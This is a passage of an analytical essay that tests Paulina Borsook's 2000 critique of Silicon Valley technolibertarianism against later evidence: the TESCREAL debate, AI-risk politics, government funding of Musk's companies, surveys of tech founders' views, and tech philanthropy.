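Goertzel also reports where Yudkowsky thought his politics came from. As a boy he lost his energy after the seventh grade, and his loving parents tried to help but failed. He recovered only when they let him run his own life, and he concluded that governments fail their citizens in the same way. Borsook traces the attitude to a programmer's habit of command, but Yudkowsky traced his to other people's well-meant attempts to help him.

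Parts of the essay support Borsook. Goertzel suspects that Extropianism gave people crisp certainties as a relief from the confusion of everyday life, much as Borsook thought the programmers she wrote about preferred computers because they were comprehensible. He recounts a 1993 exchange in which Dery asked the roboticist Hans Moravec about the social effects of intelligent machines. Moravec called them largely irrelevant, because people are "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". When Dery declined to compare the poor with extinct reptiles, Moravec replied, "But I would." Goertzel thinks Moravec was playing devil's advocate.

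But the essay's longest portrait, of Sasha Chislenko, is evidence against judging people's warmth by their doctrines. Chislenko, one of the nine people who edited More's side of the debate, grew up in the Soviet Union and regarded government as almost wholly evil. He once told Goertzel, only half joking, that air should be sold by the meter and that those who could not pay should suffocate. He was also unfailingly kind, gave his ideas away online, and helped younger thinkers without asking for anything in return. Goertzel warns against generalizing about Extropians' psychology from one man. The warning applies equally to the passage, excerpted by Mars Hill Audio, in which Borsook says she sensed "nastiness, narcissism, and lack of human warmth" beneath the libertarianism.

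### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, build a broader argument on this history in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in *First Monday* in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good, and they fund much of the work on AI risk. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

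Gebru and Torres first trace all seven ideologies back to the eugenics of twentieth-century Britain and America. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a eugenicist. They then point to the people the movements have in common. Bostrom helped to found organised transhumanism and later became one of the main thinkers behind longtermism. Yudkowsky went from the Extropians to singularitarianism and Rationalism. Goertzel, who had been wary of the Extropians in 2000, published a manifesto in 2010 for cosmism, whose followers look forward to humans merging with machines and spreading through space.

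Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share the hope of a post-human future in space, and that this hope drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do more or less anything. They object that nobody can properly test the safety of a machine with no defined purpose. They also argue that talk of benefiting all humanity lets companies avoid answering for the harm their systems do now.

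The overlap of people is real and has lasted. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports a recent online debate about AI between More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the artist Natasha Vita-More, all of them influential on the old email list. The significance of this overlap is less clear. It shows that these people read and argued with one another, but Hughes's history also shows them splitting over politics by the late 1990s. A line of descent from eugenicists does not by itself establish that the descendants kept the eugenicists' attitudes, so Gebru and Torres's case depends on evidence about what particular people believe.

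This argument does not depend on Borsook. No citation of her has been found in *The TESCREAL Bundle* or in the articles for the online magazine Truthdig in which Torres popularised the acronym. None has been found either in Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), an attack on technology billionaires' plans for AI and space, or in Mollie Gleiberman's 2023 working paper, which argues that effective altruism presents itself to the public as charity for the poor while its core focuses on AI and transhumanist aims. A footnote may yet turn up, but it would not make her a source of the argument.

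The resemblances can be explained without influence. In 2025, a quarter of a century after reviewing Borsook, Grossman reviewed Becker's *More Everything Forever* on her own site, net.wars. The review opens with her recollection of a friend who, at about the age of eight, first read of the idea of living long enough to live forever. The friend would now be 93, so that was around 1940. Hopes this old have had many critics, and two of them can easily make similar complaints without having read each other.

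### Two different complaints

The two critiques also have different targets. Borsook objects to contempt for government and a lack of fellow feeling. Gebru and Torres object to eugenic assumptions and utopian goals, often in people who say they are acting for the good of everyone. The rich acquaintance at Lake Tahoe who resented the building code is a clear example of what Borsook criticizes, whatever he thought about post-human life. An effective altruist who gives away a tenth of her salary to reduce the risk of human extinction is hardly "cyberselfish", but Gebru and Torres would still object that she was neglecting living people for the sake of imaginary ones.

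Borsook shared the later critics' dislike of utopias, telling Heise that she had never "bought" high tech's "utopian vision of itself". But in the same interview she said it was "inaccurate to think of this as a movement with agitators". The TESCREAL argument is about named movements with founders, funders and manifestos, and a critic could accept either account and reject the other.

The 2025 revival of interest in Cyberselfish brought the book together with these movements but did not establish a link between them. In their podcast interview, Durán, not Borsook, raised the prospect of a post-human future. The word "longtermism" did not exist when the book was published in 2000, though readers who discovered Borsook through Durán may suppose that she was an early critic of it.

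### Does "technolibertarian" fit the AI-risk communities?

Ozy Brennan, a writer close to the Rationalists and effective altruists, replied to Gebru and Torres in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan argues that the bundle explains little because it groups people who disagree about fundamental things, most obviously the future of AI. Yudkowsky came to believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone and now wants an international ban on building it, while the "effective accelerationists", whom Torres also connects with the bundle, want to build it as fast as possible. Knowing that someone belongs to the bundle therefore does not help predict which side they will take.

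Gebru and Torres can answer that they object to a premise both sides share, that superhuman AI is possible and will decide the future. That is a fair defence of TESCREAL as a name for a set of shared beliefs. But if the acronym is supposed to explain why companies are racing to build such systems, it matters a great deal that some of the people it covers are trying to stop them.

Brennan's objection applies even more strongly to extending Borsook's word to the same people. A 2019 survey of effective altruists by the research group Rethink Priorities found that about 72 per cent placed themselves on the left or centre left and about 3 per cent on the right or centre right. Fewer than one in ten chose "libertarian". These results differ greatly from those of the Extropians' 2002 poll, though both polls relied on volunteers. Borsook could have replied that she was describing a mindset, which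 she expected to find even in registered Democrats. The policies people want from government are a better test of that mindset than their political labels.

On this test the AI-risk communities have moved far from the Extropians. Hughes thought that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action. He found that members of the list occasionally discussed catastrophes that new technology might cause, but generally dismissed them as easy to remedy or worth the risk. In 2001 Vita-More announced a political action group to defend technology against "neo-Luddites". One of its opponents was Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned in *Wired* the year before that robots and other new technologies might make humans extinct. Yudkowsky's own institute now gives similar warnings, and people who take them seriously usually conclude that governments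 must act.

By 2026 such demands were coming from inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would place outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories and give the government power to block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and not everyone who signed the letter belongs to the AI-risk communities. But both proposals call for government action that someone who distrusts government and trusts markets would not ask for.

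Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that the company would use the rules for its own advantage. If he is right, the proposal is selfish, and the title *Cyberselfish* fits it better than Borsook's theory does. She wrote about people who despised the government while taking its help, whereas Amodei is asking the government to take more power over his own company.

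## Which of Borsook's observations held up

### Dependence on government

Borsook complained that the tech industry despised government even though government had been "so verrry verrry good" to it, a phrase that Durán quotes in his foreword for The Nerd Reich. Much better figures than hers now exist, at least for Elon Musk's companies. The Washington Post (2025) found that these companies had received $38 billion in contracts, loans, subsidies and tax credits over about twenty years, not counting classified work. Fortune (2025) reported that governments had promised almost two-thirds of that total in the last five years. In 2024 alone, governments committed at least $6.3 billion.

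The $38 billion includes both gifts and purchases. About $22.6 billion went to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, according to The American Bazaar, and much of SpaceX's government business is selling launches. The carmaker Tesla borrowed $465 million from the Department of Energy in 2010 and repaid it early. Musk denies that NASA subsidises SpaceX and, according to Gizmodo, forecast that the agency would provide less than 5 per cent of the company's revenue in 2026.

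But NASA is only one of SpaceX's government customers. According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026), US agencies provided a fifth of the company's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. That revenue includes Musk's AI company xAI and his social network X, which SpaceX absorbed in February 2026, so the rocket business probably depended on the government even more. The government's share is now shrinking. According to Dobler's *Musk erwartet weniger als 10 % Staatsumsatz bei SpaceX* (2026), Musk expects it to fall below 10 per cent, although the government is paying more than it did a year ago, because the rest of the company has grown faster. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* gives the AI division's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $2.6 billion, against $962 million for the space business.

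The government also depends on SpaceX, which in 2025 flew 11 of its 12 larger national security missions and every American cargo and crew flight to the International Space Station. When President Trump threatened that June to end Musk's contracts and subsidies, Michigan Public (2025) reported some scepticism that he could realistically do so. Borsook's description of an ungrateful dependant doesn't quite fit a supplier that the state would struggle to replace.

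AI companies sell to the government too, but on a much smaller scale. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies must still compete for the actual orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Even the full $200 million would be less than a tenth of what SpaceX's AI division took in during that quarter of 2026. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed to use seven companies' systems on its classified networks. It left out Anthropic because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use, according to Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026). A company that depended on military money would have found it harder to keep to its position.

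The evidence that the industry denies its dependence on government is weaker. SpaceX tells investors in its prospectus, "We are the primary launch provider for the U.S. government." In her Yale talk, Borsook called T. J. Rodgers, the head of Cypress Semiconductor, "Mr. Technolibertarian." Yet Rodgers had started petitions with the Cato Institute asking industry leaders to renounce corporate welfare, so he must have known that they received it. Pountain (2000), who reviewed the book for *Political Quarterly* after almost twenty years in the computer industry, had come to think of the industry as nearly part of the public sector. So Borsook was right that government money matters a great deal to parts of the industry, and some of its leaders resent the government anyway. But she was wrong to suggest that they generally fail to see what it pays for.

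### Hostility to regulation

In 2001, Borsook listed "All government and regulation is bad" among the tenets of technolibertarianism. The best test of whether technology leaders believe this is a February 2017 survey reported in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019). The researchers registered their predictions, then wrote to 4,245 founders and chief executives chosen at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of these, 691 replied, most of them millionaires. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

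The entrepreneurs were mostly Democrats, and three-quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. Some 82 per cent wanted universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 83 per cent favoured raising taxes on incomes above $1 million. But 82 per cent also thought it too hard to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted labour unions to have less influence, against 18 per cent of Democratic donors. Broockman and colleagues then asked everyone to choose between four combinations of views. The percentages choosing each were:

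| | Technology entrepreneurs | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly, tax the wealthy for social programmes | 17.9 | 62.6 | 2.8 | 31.8 |
| Don't regulate tightly, do tax the wealthy | 60.1 | 34.7 | 20.9 | 30.3 |
| Regulate tightly, don't tax the wealthy | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 9.1 |
| Neither | 19.3 | 1.5 | 74.7 | 28.8 |

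No other group had a majority for the second combination. The entrepreneurs' dislike of regulation also went beyond their own interests. Broockman and colleagues asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares at busy times, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise their prices on holidays. Among the entrepreneurs, 93 per cent thought Uber's increases were fair and 96 per cent thought the florists' were. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the public thought the florists' increases were unfair.

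Borsook was therefore right about regulation and markets, but wrong about "all government". In the survey, 23.5 per cent of the entrepreneurs said they would like to live in a society where government provides only defence and police, compared with 5.1 per cent of Democratic donors and 43.8 per cent of ordinary Democrats. At Yale she had also summed up the culture's attitude as "I've got mine, so screw you", which is hard to reconcile with the entrepreneurs' strong support for taxing the rich. Supporting a tax in a questionnaire doesn't commit anyone to paying it, but the industry's political donations at the time also went mostly to Democrats. The survey cannot show what founders think now, or what the few richest of them thought at the time.

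The politics of AI has since provided more evidence for her view. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In August, a political action committee called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it wants a single set of federal rules to replace separate state laws on AI. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

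Anthropic opposed the ban and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Some months later, its chief executive called for the government to have the power to block risky training. The companies that wanted the state laws gone were asking Washington to overrule elected state legislatures. Their hostility to regulation fits Borsook's description, but it relies on a strong central government.

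### Ordinary politics

Borsook thought technolibertarians "typically can't be bothered" with this kind of lobbying. At Yale she wondered why both presidential candidates were courting an industry that "for the most part, could care less".

Musk spent about $291 million on the 2024 election. Most of it went through America PAC, a committee he set up, and some supported other Republicans, though Durán writes that it went into Trump's campaign. Musk then went to Washington to run the Department of Government Efficiency, an office for cutting federal spending. One man's spending doesn't show what is typical, but the industry had changed politically long before 2024. Broockman and colleagues describe how Google, Wikipedia and other internet companies asked visitors in 2012 to contact Congress about a copyright bill, which then lost its support. By 2018 candidates were calling Silicon Valley a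 "political ATM".

Joel Schlosberg's December 2025 reply for The Garrison Center quotes the "can't be bothered" remark against Borsook. This is slightly unfair, since she wrote it in the present tense about people she had met in the 1990s. But it is a fair reply to anyone who offers the book as a guide to Musk, because he did what she said such people don't do. Schlosberg objects to the same conduct on libertarian grounds, since he wants to free the web from "political logrolling".

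### One sector among many

Schlosberg's other example is better, because in it Borsook was looking ahead. In the 2001 paperback, she expected technolibertarianism to persist "long after high tech has retreated to being just one industrial sector among many". The dot-com crash had begun the year before, so a retreat must have seemed likely.

The decline Borsook expected in the technology industry never came. By 2018, according to Broockman and colleagues, the five most valuable public companies in the United States were all technology companies, and the industry's share of the 400 richest Americans had tripled over several decades. SpaceX was valued at $2 trillion when it joined the stock market in June 2026, though Gerut (2026) reports that it had lost almost $500 billion of this by August. Stock prices exaggerate these companies' current share of the economy. SpaceX's initial valuation was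 more than a hundred times its 2025 revenue, so investors were mostly paying for growth they expected later. Borsook also gave no date, and the industry may yet shrink, but after twenty-five years of growth, her expectation was wrong.

The mistake barely weakens her main point in that sentence, that the ideology would last. It counts more against the view of some admirers that she foresaw how powerful these men would become.

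### Giving

Borsook said at Yale that in high tech "philanthropy is not a sign of having arrived", though it had been for earlier newly rich Americans. She told Durán in her Nerd Reich interview that the industry gives as a cat gives its owner a dead rat, without asking whether anyone wants it. It has technology to give, and "that's all we're interested in". According to the *Publishers Weekly* review of the book, Borsook also thought the magnates disliked human-services charities because the work was messy and hard to measure.

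This was already doubtful when the book came out. The same review pointed out that Bill Gates had given away billions, and by 2025 his foundation had spent more than $100 billion, much of it on vaccines and other health work in poor countries. MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon, had given more than $26 billion by the end of that year, largely in unrestricted gifts to organisations such as food banks and colleges. Neither donor gave only technology. Borsook might reply that both fortunes come from the Seattle area, which she regarded as very different from Silicon Valley.

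Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised in 2015 to give away 99 per cent of their Facebook shares during their lives. Ten years later they made Biohub, which applies AI to biology, the main focus of their philanthropy. That may prove useful, but it does look like throwing technology at a problem. Dustin Moskovitz, another founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, became the largest funders of effective altruism. The organisation they set up, formerly Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving, had directed more than $4 billion in grants by 2025. It is a leading funder of work on AI risk, but it has also paid for many mosquito nets.

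Effective altruism suggests that Borsook was wrong about how much the industry's rich would give but noticed something about how they would give. Its donors compare charities by numbers such as the cost of saving one life, so a shelter or a youth club, whose benefits are hard to count, does badly. Defenders can argue that this method saves more lives. The movement's good intentions did not protect it from misconduct by a rich donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was another of its main donors, was giving while his exchange misused customers' deposits, until the exchange collapsed in 2022.

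Borsook's claim that the rich of high tech give little away has held up poorly, since some of the largest donors in history made their money in technology. But neither a list of famous donors nor Borsook's anecdotes can show how generous the ordinary technology millionaire is. That would take a comparison with equally rich people in other industries.

### The personality defect

Borsook's best-known claim is the hardest to test. She said that technolibertarians "make a philosophy out of a personality defect", meaning a difficulty with other people. To show this, she would have needed to measure the defect separately from the politics and find it more often in technolibertarians than in engineers with other views, and she did neither. She met people whose opinions struck her as cold, inferred that they were cold people, and then used their coldness to explain their opinions. She told her Yale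 audience that any account of a culture is open to the observer's biases. Gibson (2001), in *Perception and Misperception*, accused her of something worse than bias, which was building a caricature out of the worst traits she could find.

The 2017 survey did not measure warmth or empathy, but it asked about some related attitudes. The entrepreneurs scored very low on authoritarianism, which Broockman and colleagues measured with questions such as whether children should learn obedience or self-reliance. The entrepreneurs were also unusually concerned about people in other countries, and 44 per cent thought that trade policy should put the well-being of people abroad ahead of Americans' well-being. These answers do not seem to show a lack of fellow feeling.

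When Durán asked her in 2025 where the billionaires' "lack of humanity" came from, Borsook warned that she was entering "very risky territory" and wondered how many of them were on the autism spectrum. She said that autistic people can be sweet and considerate but may not be good at imagining what others feel. She also suggested that men who grew up on shooting games might have learned to see other people as wallpaper or targets. Durán, who preferred to blame wealth and power, replied that people now know much more about autism and that some technology leaders claim it almost as a badge of honour. Borsook called the question a "chicken and egg problem", because Americans in general had fewer friends and spent more time on screens.

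Borsook's own description of autism contradicts her explanation. If autistic people can be sweet and considerate, autism does not account for the nastiness and narcissism she sensed in the people she wrote about. Durán's alternative avoids blaming a disability, but he has no more evidence for it than she had for hers. In 2018 Broockman and colleagues surveyed students at Stanford, the university that produces the most founders of technology companies, and found that computer science students already favoured regulation less than biology students did. Some of them may have been thinking of their future careers. But wealth and power cannot explain a twenty-year-old's opinion of regulation, and nothing in the survey suggests that a defect does.

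### Whether it was prophecy

The reissue's publisher says Borsook "foresaw" what would happen once the industry became richer, and Durán calls the book prophecy. The Austin Chronicle's *Technically Speaking* (2000) treated it as a set of warnings about a future run by technolibertarians. But Wendy Grossman, reviewing it for Times Higher Education in November 2000, thought the real question was how far their outlook would affect policy in Washington, and complained that Borsook "never quite nails down a prediction".

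She had come closest in the 1996 essay, where she said that Silicon Valley's ideology would matter because of the money behind it. That was correct but not very daring. Brian Doherty argued in *Reason* in 2025 that the industry's libertarianism was common knowledge. Louis Rossetto, who founded *Wired*, had written a cover story praising libertarianism for the *New York Times* magazine in 1971. Schlosberg adds that other critics of the internet boom had published before her. Still, the books he names dealt with the technology's false promises and the people who worked in the boom, while Borsook paid more attention to what the boom's winners believed about government.

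Borsook claims less for *Cyberselfish* than any of her admirers do. In 2026 she told Plutopia News Network, "I don't even think it's that great a book," called it a "travelogue pastiche" and said that she hadn't been making an argument. The book can reasonably be called prophetic in the sense that it gave a warning, but Borsook wrongly expected others in the Bay Area to keep the men she wrote about in check.
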